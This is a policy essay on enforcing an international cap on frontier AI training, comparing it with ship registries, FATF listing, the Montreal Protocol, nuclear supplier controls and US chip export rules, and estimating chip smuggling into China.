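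Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the three largest ship registries. At the start of 2026, these held about 1.1 billion of the world's 2.5 billion tons of carrying capacity, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The Marshall Islands, with a population of about 40,000, had nearly 13% of the world total. The ten largest open registries hold 55% of merchant tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

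Port inspections largely keep shipowners from escaping strict safety rules by changing flags. Fourteen European countries agreed in Paris in 1982 to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships, and countries in Asia and the Pacific made a similar agreement in Tokyo in 1993. Inspectors check a visiting ship against international safety and pollution conventions, and can hold it in port until the owner repairs it. Under the main conventions, inspectors must treat ships from states that haven't joined no more favorably than other ships, so an owner gains nothing in these ports by registering in one of those states.

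The port authorities also share their findings and rank flags by how their ships perform. Ships with a badly ranked flag can expect more inspections, and delaying a large ship can cost tens of thousands of dollars a day. Registries therefore have a commercial reason to keep substandard ships out. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reports that Liberia was in the top category of both the Paris and Tokyo rankings in 2025. Liberia, the world's biggest open registry, has become fairly respectable because its customers need access to other countries' ports.

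### Tankers that avoid the system

Inspections work less well on ships that don't need those ports. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments banned most imports of Russian oil and barred their shipping and insurance companies from helping to carry it elsewhere unless it sold below a set price. Traders bought old tankers, hid who owned them and sailed them without Western insurance, mostly to customers in Asia. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1,000 such ships, or 15–20% of the world's tanker fleet.

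Most of the large registries have been removing these ships, which then move to small or fake registries. By December 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had identified 587 ships of all kinds under false flags (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Owners are also changing flags faster. The average time between a sanction and a new registration halved in 2025, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

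A ship with a false flag has no state to protect it, so European navies can board it. After they began doing so, many owners responded by switching to the Russian flag. Russia's registry grew from 280 ships to 382 between January 2025 and June 2026, according to CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026). FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports that 50 Russian-flagged shadow tankers delivered Russian oil in September 2026, up from 22 a year earlier. Russian warships have begun to escort tankers past the European states that inspect them.

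Sanctions and boarding ships made this trade more expensive but didn't end it. Sanctioned shadow tankers carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude that month. The trade survived because large customers outside the coalition wanted the oil and a nuclear-armed state was willing to protect the tankers. An AI project with the same two advantages would be just as hard to stop.

The fleet also leaves others to pay for its accidents. The *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker built in 2001 and carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman. The cleanup will cost an estimated $200–500 million. The company that owned the ship had already dissolved, and no insurer has come forward.

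### How a small club polices global finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, largely because it publishes lists of those that don't comply.

FATF reviewers examine a country's laws and how well it enforces them. If they find serious gaps, the country may go on the "gray list" until it has carried out an agreed plan. The worst cases go on the "black list", and the FATF can ask governments to restrict financial dealings with them. The FATF can't fine anyone, but banks in New York and London check customers from listed countries more closely, or drop them, because the banks' own regulators can fine them for mistakes. This makes it slower and more expensive for companies in listed countries to move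 money abroad.

Listing worked well at first. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF listed 23 countries and territories, and by 2006 all of them had changed their rules enough to leave the list. One was Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people. It had licensed some 400 banks that had little more than a shared mailbox, and it abolished them. The FATF put the United Arab Emirates, a possible host for frontier AI training, on its gray list in 2022. The country tightened its rules and left the list in 2024.

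Researchers disagree about how much economic damage a listing does. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that gray-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Matthew Collin and colleagues found in 2016 that listed countries received up to 10% fewer international payments. Robert Kudrle found no consistent effect on investment from earlier blacklists of tax havens. Fear of a listing may change a government's behavior even where the damage is small.

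Changing the law is also easier than stopping the crime. The evidence that countries pass the laws the FATF wants is much stronger than the evidence that criminals launder less money. The lists have also failed with governments already cut off from Western banks, such as Iran and North Korea, which have each spent more than a decade on the black list.

### How frontier training compares

Frontier AI training resembles these activities in some respects and differs sharply in others.

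| | Hidden deposits | Ships under open flags | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to move | Minutes | Days, since only the papers change | Hours if chips are free; months or years if someone must build a site |
| Visibility | Low unless banks report | High, though the owner may be hidden | High for large sites, low for the work inside |
| Physical needs | Almost none | Ports, fuel and repairs | Chips, electricity and cooling |
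| Need for foreign customers | High | High | High for a commercial host, low for a government program |
| Harm from one small haven | Some lost tax | A regional disaster | Possibly worldwide |

The largest difference between a tax haven and a haven for AI training is how much each can absorb. Between 2007 and 2011, foreign deposits in Hong Kong grew by about $65 billion, and its banks needed no new buildings or machines to accept them. A data center can't take on more work once its chips are busy. A developer that wants to move a 10²⁶ FLOP training run needs tens of thousands of free chips, and if the parties have stopped selling chips, it can get them only by displacing other users. The last remaining haven could charge very high prices, as Elsayyad and Konrad would predict, but it couldn't take in every developer that had left the other countries.

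The tax evidence therefore gives too pessimistic a picture of a high limit on training, but it is a better guide to a low one. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs so few chips that a customer could rent them in many countries. Under an agreement with that limit, training could easily move to countries that hadn't signed, as offshore activity did in 2009.

Tax enforcement improved when governments stopped asking about individual suspects and made banks report on everyone. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly make companies that run data centers report on all their customers, since these companies already know how much computing each customer uses. However, Parrinello describes leaked records from an Isle of Man bank that did not have to report 81% of the relevant wealth, because the duty had passed to smaller firms, some of which the account owners controlled. An AI agreement should therefore place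 the duty on whoever operates the chips, not on a reseller that might belong to the developer.

States can inspect foreign ships in their ports wherever the ships are registered, but a training run never has to enter another state's territory. The finished model can be sent abroad over a network, and inspectors there can't tell from its parameters alone how much computation went into it. The parties can instead restrict the supply of inputs, mainly chips, or the developer's access to their markets. Shipping is harder to regulate in other ways, because the world has around 116,000 merchant ships and a ship works equally well under any flag. Far fewer sites are large enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and none of them can move.

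A list like the FATF's could work even better for AI than for finance. Thousands of banks have to apply the FATF's lists, while a handful of chip makers and cloud companies could cut off most of a listed country's supply of computing power. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects the fear that companies will move to laxer countries to push states with similar interests into clubs, but also expects competition between those states to work against this. However, a list puts the most pressure on countries that depend on foreign business, as Nauru did. A government that wants AI for its own use and is already under sanctions has much less to lose.

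An AI agreement has less room for failure than any of the three precedents suggests. If Denmark taxes 70% of what people used to hide, it recovers most of the lost revenue. An AI agreement that stopped 70% of dangerous projects could still fail to prevent a catastrophe, because one of the remaining projects might be enough to cause it.

The successful reforms also took a long time. The OECD began its campaign against tax havens in 1998, and banks did not start automatic reporting under the common standard until 2016. Governments could spend those 18 years correcting a weak agreement because each year of delay cost them only that year's taxes. If outsiders can reach the frontier within a couple of years, an AI agreement would have to cover the important hosts from the start.

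## Trade restrictions against states outside a treaty

A treaty can bring in important hosts early if staying out leaves them worse off than joining. The parties can do this by refusing to trade some needed good with states that haven't joined. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) lists such restrictions among the most common treaty provisions on non-parties.

When parties to a treaty refuse to trade with states outside it, the refusal hurts those states more as the treaty grows. While few states have joined, a non-party can trade with the many others outside, and the parties are the ones that lose markets. Once most have joined, the non-party has few trading partners left. There is a tipping point somewhere in between, beyond which every remaining state does better to join and membership grows by itself.

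### Five countries and a trade ban

The economist Scott Barrett modeled trade sanctions in environmental treaties in 1997. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives a version of the model simple enough to work through by hand.

Five identical countries each decide whether to hold back from something harmful. A country that holds back gives all five, itself included, a benefit of 2, but gives up a private gain of 5. Holding back therefore leaves it 3 worse off, whatever the others do. If trade isn't tied to holding back, no country holds back and each gets 5, although each would get 10 if they all did.

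Now suppose that trade with each partner is worth 3, and that treaty members trade only with one another, which leaves non-members to trade among themselves. If k of the other four countries have joined, the payoffs are:

joining = 2(k + 1) + 3k

staying out = 5 + 2k + 3(4 − k)

| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from joining | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
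| Payoff from staying out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

A country does better by joining once three others have joined. Two outcomes are stable, one in which no country joins and each gets 17, and one in which all join and each gets 22. Moving from the first to the second is difficult because a country that joins alone gets only 2.

The result depends on how much trade is worth. If it is worth 1 per partner, a country wants to join only after all four others have. If it is worth less than 0.75 per partner, the threat of losing trade never works, because trade with all four others is worth less than the 3 that a country gains by carrying on. So a trade ban can't persuade a government to join if it values a frontier AI project more than its trade with all the parties.

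In this example, each new member adds the same benefit, as in a summed-effort problem. For a weakest-link harm, suppose instead that each country gets 10 if all five hold back and nothing if even one does not. As the number of other members rises from zero to four, a country gets 0, 3, 6, 9 or 22 by joining and 17, 14, 11, 8 or 5 by staying out. The tipping point is still three, but a treaty that stops short of full membership is much worse for its members. If one country wants the activity so badly that it stays out anyway, each of the four members gets 9, compared with 17 if there had been no treaty.

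A treaty can remove the risk of going first by taking effect only once enough states have ratified it. The required number should be close to the point at which the remaining states do better by joining than by staying out. It should not be every state, since that would give each one a veto.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in a game played for money by groups of five students at two German universities. In one version, trade was worth 1 per partner and any single player could impose the trade link on the whole group. All 20 groups tried it, and fewer than half managed to cooperate. In another version, the link took effect only if four players voted for it, and anyone who voted for it then had to hold back. Fifteen of the 20 groups adopted it and cooperated. They were slower to start, with only eight adopting it at the first vote.

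### Climate clubs

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a variant called a climate club. Its members adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. The tariff applies to goods in general, so it can hurt a country that doesn't need any particular product from the club. In his simulations, the carbon price and the tariff determined whether all, some or no countries joined.

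Nordhaus assumes that all countries agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg don't find such a promise credible, since a country that faces a tariff does better by imposing one in return. Retaliation raises the tipping point and in some cases removes any reason to join. Eichner and Pethig used another model in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (2015) and found that threatening outsiders with an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how much the countries differed.

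Members of an AI agreement could also threaten general tariffs, which would pressure even a state with enough chips of its own. But a large holdout could retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over the global minimum tax.

### What the Montreal Protocol banned

The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were CFCs and halons. Article 4 restricts trade with non-parties. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how these restrictions were introduced.

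| Trade with non-parties | When the ban began |
|---|---|
| Imports of the main CFCs and halons | January 1990 |
| Exports of the main CFCs and halons | January 1993 |
| Imports of listed products containing them, such as refrigerators | Within a year of May 1992 |
| Imports and exports of other CFCs and two solvents | August 1993 |
| Imports of goods made with these chemicals but not containing them | Never |

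The parties gave up on the last ban in 1993. Experts had told them that finding traces of the chemicals would cost far more than it was worth, and that CFCs used to clean electronics left no trace. Parties also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and could not provide new subsidies for those exports. The current text, UNEP's *Article 4*, lets the parties exempt a state from the trade restrictions if it fully complies with the treaty's limits, even if it hasn't joined.

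The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for about 82% of world consumption of ozone-depleting substances. By September 1997 it had 163 parties. The 24 states still outside had about 120 million people in total, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the substances. In 2009 it became one of the first two treaties that every member of the United Nations had ratified.

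### How much the trade clause achieved

South Korea is the strongest case for the Montreal Protocol's trade clause. Its production of the controlled chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mostly made in factories that could lose their American and European customers if the parties banned goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined in 1992, a year before the parties decided against that ban because it was impractical. The threat may have worked partly because nobody yet knew the parties couldn't carry it out.

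China and India are better evidence that aid persuaded states to join. Both made clear that they would join only if rich countries helped to pay. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million for when China and India joined. Few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined by then, although the trade clause had been in the treaty since 1987. Membership rose quickly afterwards, but the first import ban also began in 1990, so it is unclear from the timing how much of the rise was due to aid and how much to trade restrictions.

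Scholars agree that the trade clause helped. Duncan Brack concluded in a book on the subject that it contributed significantly to attracting signatories. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used the dates when countries ratified the treaty to estimate how they influenced one another. Barrett and Dannenberg cite this as evidence that, because of the trade restriction, early members caused others to join, as the tipping model predicts.

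In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) considers the trade ban the main incentive to take part and says that the parties never had to impose it. The threat was credible because carrying it out would also have served the parties' own interests, by keeping production from moving abroad. He lists other advantages, including the aid and the companies' interests. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of these incentives. It suggests that the fund brought in China and India, and that the trade restrictions then made joining worthwhile for practically every other country.

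Substitutes were also cheaper than industry had predicted. Texas Instruments saved over $300,000 a year by redesigning its electronics production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. A government that gives up frontier AI has no comparable replacement, unless the parties offer it access to existing models.

The treaty also required little of developing countries at first, since they had ten years longer than rich ones to comply. China's consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals almost doubled between 1986 and 1994, from 46,600 to 90,900 tons (weighted by the damage they do to ozone). The ozone layer could survive that delay. A similar grace period in an AI agreement would let a new member train the systems the agreement was meant to prevent, and would also make smuggling easier. Traders smuggled an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year in the 1990s, often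 by disguising them as recycled material or as goods that countries could still legally buy.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and divides the chemicals it controls into three lists. Parties may not transfer chemicals on the first list, which covers nerve agents and other weapons, to non-parties. Since 2000 they also may not trade chemicals on the second list with non-parties, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas but also inks and dyes. The third list contains chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Parties may sell these to a non-party if its government certifies that they are for peaceful purposes and won't be passed on.

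These restrictions put some pressure even on the United States. Before the Senate voted on the treaty in April 1997, American chemical companies warned that staying out could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

The convention now has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Military considerations seem to outweigh any lost trade in chemicals for Egypt, North Korea and Israel. Syria joined only in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a nerve gas attack near Damascus.

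### Nuclear suppliers and the exception for India

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier states responded by agreeing on common rules for nuclear exports. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. In 1992 the group decided that a state other than the five recognized nuclear powers could buy reactors and fuel only if it let international inspectors into all its nuclear facilities.

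India refused to do this, and by 2008 the restrictions had left it so short of uranium that its reactors were running at about half their capacity. But it kept its weapons and stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In September 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner, persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its trade restrictions, even though India remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors, and Russia, France and Kazakhstan were soon selling it fuel. China later agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, another state outside the treaty, which many members thought broke the group's rules.

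The restrictions penalized India economically for decades, but India held out until the suppliers were no longer willing to impose them. A large state that refused to join an AI agreement might expect suppliers to relent in the same way, particularly if one of the main suppliers wanted it as an ally.

### The Khan network

Buyers could also get around the big suppliers. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, back to Pakistan. He built a network of middlemen to equip Pakistan's weapons program and later used the network to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

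The network placed its orders where controls were weak. A factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge parts, and its owners said they didn't know what the parts were for. Trading companies in Dubai hid where shipments were going. In October 2003, American and British intelligence tracked a cargo of these parts on the *BBC China*, and the ship's German owner agreed to divert it to Italy before it reached Libya. Libya gave up its program two months later.

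Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Libya were all parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time. Better customs checks and export laws might have closed this route, but adding more states to the treaty would not have. Malaysia and the Emirates are also two of the most likely hosts for frontier AI training outside an agreement.

In April 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of the materials for making them. The Council can bind all UN members, so the resolution applied to every government without needing its signature. Many states were slow to comply, and the resolution set no penalty for those that didn't.

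The UN Security Council could order every state to prevent forbidden AI training in the same way. But any of its five permanent members could veto such an order, so it would not help against the United States or China. Other governments might also resent it. Barrett recalls that many states without a seat were angry when Britain brought climate change before the Council.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI

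These cases suggest that a trade restriction works best when outsiders need the good, few suppliers sell it, and those suppliers stay united and can bear the lost sales. The parties to an AI agreement could withhold chips, rented computing power and access to finished models.

| | AI services | Rented computing power | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders need it | Partly, since downloadable models can replace many services | Yes, unless they have their own chips | Yes, to expand or replace what they have |
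| Few suppliers | Few for the best closed models | Five American companies own most of it, but many smaller ones rent it out | Very few |
| Suppliers stay united | Unlikely without both the United States and China | Hard, because a state outside may own data centers | Possible if China joins |
| Suppliers can bear the loss | Probably | Probably, if rivals can't take the customers | Hardest for chip makers |

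Withholding AI services gives the parties the least leverage, because a state that lost its subscriptions could switch to downloadable models that are only months behind. Few governments would give up a project they considered vital to keep those subscriptions.

Rented computing power is like nuclear fuel in that the customer needs a steady supply, which the supplier can stop within a day. Chips are more like reactors, which keep working after the seller stops supplying new ones. A ban on chips would therefore hurt a state without chips immediately but take longer to hurt one with a large stock. Unlike a tariff, the ban would also take away the means of carrying out a forbidden training run, whether or not the state ever joined the treaty.

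If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes further than the Montreal Protocol. Only parties could own or operate chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues would also offer states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, so that states benefit from joining as well as avoid a penalty.

The chip makers' interests may be the weakest part of the plan. CFC producers could sell their customers a replacement, but a cap on training would reduce demand in the chip makers' biggest markets while the treaty barred them from selling to states outside it. Sales of chips for running permitted models might make up for some of the loss. If not, the companies would press their governments for exceptions, and a rich state outside the treaty would be an attractive customer.

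But the parties would have a strong reason to carry out the threat. A government that believes one foreign project could cause a catastrophe makes itself safer by withholding chips from it, even if its own companies lose money.

Parties could also refuse to buy from non-parties. A ban on AI services from developers that broke the limit would hurt a state that hosts commercial developers, but not a military program. The ban also couldn't easily extend to goods that companies had designed with a forbidden model, because a car or a drug may show no sign of which model its designers used. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up on restricting imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them for the same reason.

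### Trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to ban imports or exports of goods, or to treat one member's goods worse than another's. A WTO member outside the treaty could therefore challenge a chip ban. A separate agreement covers cloud access and AI services, and a government's duties under it depend partly on which sectors it has promised to open.

Both agreements have a security exception. Since 2019, WTO panels have insisted on checking whether a government's use of the exception is justified, and in 2022 they rejected American claims that it covered tariffs on steel and aluminum. A ban based on the risk of a global catastrophe would be easier to defend, though no panel has ruled on such a case. The exceptions also cover measures that a state takes under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so a Security Council resolution would give the ban a much stronger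 legal basis.

According to the OECD, by 1997 no government had brought a formal WTO case against the trade rules of the Montreal Protocol or any other environmental treaty, partly because few wanted to challenge a treaty that so many had signed. An AI agreement among a handful of states would be less protected from such a challenge. It could exempt non-parties that comply with its rules, as the Montreal Protocol does, which would make it easier to argue that its trade ban was meant to prevent dangerous training and not to favor members' companies.

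## Controls on chip supply as a substitute for membership

A ban on selling chips doesn't require the buyer's government to agree. It binds the sellers, and a few governments can fine or prosecute nearly every company that sells advanced AI chips. A state that never signed a limit on frontier AI might therefore be unable to get enough chips to exceed it. The United States has restricted exports of these chips since October 2022, mainly to hold back China, so there is now some evidence of how well such controls work and where chips get past them.

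### How supplier controls reach a non-party

Governments that control the supply have four main tools:

- Export licenses. The seller needs permission to ship chips to a given country, and the government can refuse or allow only a certain number.
- Conditions on use. A license can forbid the buyer to resell the chips, rent them to certain customers or train models above a limit.
- Tracking. Checks after the sale can show that a chip has moved to another country.
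- Refusal of chip-making machines. A buyer that loses access to chips then can't easily make its own.

American controls also reach chips made abroad with American technology, so the United States can require a license even for a chip that a Taiwanese factory ships to Brazil. In December 2024 it extended its rules to more foreign-made goods and revised its controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-making equipment, according to the law firm Covington (2024).

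A state could try to get around a ban on Nvidia's chips by designing its own chip and ordering it from TSMC. American rules therefore require factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is for AI data centers and needs a license. The presumption holds unless the designer has approval or other evidence rebuts it. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule left designers from some countries fewer ways to rebut it.

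### The Secure Chips Agreement

American chip controls depend mostly on where a buyer is based. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making access to chips depend on how a state regulates AI. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would set standards for overseeing frontier training and check whether states met them. The parties could export large numbers of state-of-the-art chips only to states the agency had certified. A state that failed the check would get no new chips until it complied.

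The model for controls on chip supply is Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ties nuclear exports to international inspections. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively. Belfield expects them to refuse to supply a "compute haven" that undercut their own rules and companies.

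The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique ID, and sellers report each transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers document who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. New chips carry security features. These could confirm a chip's location, limit how many other chips it can work with, or let the parties restrict it remotely.
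4. The parties stop selling to states that haven't joined the inspection system.

Belfield says advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete. That is true for a company trying to stay at the frontier, but it does little to enforce a fixed limit on training. An H100 bought in 2023 will perform as many operations in 2028, if it still works, and better algorithms will get more out of each operation. Belfield acknowledges that significant algorithmic improvements or advances in distributed training would make the proposal much less compelling.

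Another objection is that the agreement would divide the world into states that are allowed a powerful technology and states that are not, a common complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield thinks large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent this. The reply is that American controls already affect the whole market, and the agreement would at least give restricted states a way to regain access. This is a good answer for China, but a state that can now buy chips freely would face a new restriction.

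### American rules from 2025 to 2026

The United States came closest to a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, countries under an arms embargo could buy almost none, and most others faced a basic cap of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies.

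Even this cap would not have enforced a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 50,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in about two months and a run the size of Grok 4's in under ten months. The rule would have slowed the growth of large clusters but would not have prevented a determined government from building one.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The government formally withdrew it in November 2026. Buyers may have reacted before the rule was due to apply. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, two months before that date, compared with $402 million a year earlier. Malaysia was building many data centers anyway, so the rule probably doesn't explain all of the increase. But if all of that month's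 exports had been AI servers at $500,000 for 16 H100s, they would have contained about 60,000 chips. A treaty that announced a ban months ahead would give outsiders time to stock up.

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports to China. It had presumed it would refuse applications to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but began to review them case by case. The chips pass through an American laboratory on the way to China and incur a 25% tariff. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks these sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term, and warns that it is hard to verify how the chips are used.

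The November 2026 rule again tightened controls on remote access and on shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS can add countries to this list. The rule also restored earlier license requirements for three larger groups of countries, which have long included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

None of these rules depended on whether the buyer's government limits AI training, so a state with no such limit can buy freely if the US government trusts it. The parties to an agreement could use the same offices and legal powers, but they would have to write a different test for who gets chips.

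### Malaysia's request for a list

On December 1, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his government couldn't enforce the American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He asked the United States for the names of the importers and data center operators. More than a year and a half earlier, Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported.

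Since 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. In October 2026, its customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). They had seized 72 more in June. But the government can't learn from export and transit permits which chips arrive and stay.

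The sellers know who bought the chips, and American officials can find out through license applications and exporters' reports. But only the host government can send an inspector to the building that houses the chips. Belfield's registry would solve much of this problem if the parties shared it with importing states, and Malaysia could keep it up to date without joining a treaty.

Malaysia also shows the power and limits of supplier pressure. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company it suspects of diverting chips to China, along with six related firms. Malaysia then told the operators of 117 approved data center projects not to deal with any of them. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit, or about $57 billion at Fortune's exchange rate. But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would not accept conditions that kept China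 from investing and producing chips there.

### How many chips leak

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The number of physical chips is fewer, about 466,000, because many of them are faster than an H100. The median estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

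Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One starts with indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted on the way to their supposed buyers. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks found about 86,000 at its sites.

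The researchers then lowered the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Next, they raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but also considered rates from 10% to well above half. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000.

The other method starts with the dealers who sell smuggled chips inside China, where selling them isn't illegal. Reporters had found dozens of these dealers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. About 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, which are typical values within those ranges, would give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 2025 and added about a fifth for chips that buyers had smuggled in without a dealer, which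 gives a median of 700,000.

The agreement between the two methods is reassuring but not conclusive, because some of the same cases appear in both and both rely on guesses about what reporters and prosecutors missed. I trust the low end more than the exact median, because the documented allegations alone come close to it. Smuggling seems to have tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000. Epoch AI links part of the growth to a temporary American ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and says the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow.

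Customs records also suggest that chips have been smuggled into China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, analyzes a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. At $500,000 for 16 chips, that would buy about 100,000 H100s. Differences in how customs offices classify goods could explain some of the gap. Epoch AI's total probably already includes many of these chips, so the two figures can't be added together.

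C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions and found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, often within larger contracts. These amounts are tiny next to a $3.2 billion gap, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the problem. The findings are therefore more useful as evidence of how chips travel than as an estimate of the total number.

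Researchers have also reported traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces can show what kind of chip a developer used, but the developer could have rented the chips abroad.

### Checking where a chip is

Smuggling is hard to detect partly because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, about a study of ways to check a chip's location after export. The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Physical inspections met all four criteria, as did an electronic method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Video inspections, mailed-in chips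 and companies' own inventory software were not secure enough, and neither were satellite positioning or methods that infer a chip's location from its network connections.

The timing method works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the signal has traveled both ways in that time, so the chip can be at most 200 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer, and a smuggler could only lengthen that time.

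The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in none of them did inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. Still, they say the timing method has serious limits and recommend inspections as a follow-up. One weakness is that the chip proves its identity with a stored secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone who holds the chip might extract the key and then have another device answer from the approved location. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognized up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

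A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. When it stops responding, the authorities learn that something may be wrong, but not where the chip has gone.

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips and report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they found a problem, and that the bill doesn't require a switch that disables chips remotely.

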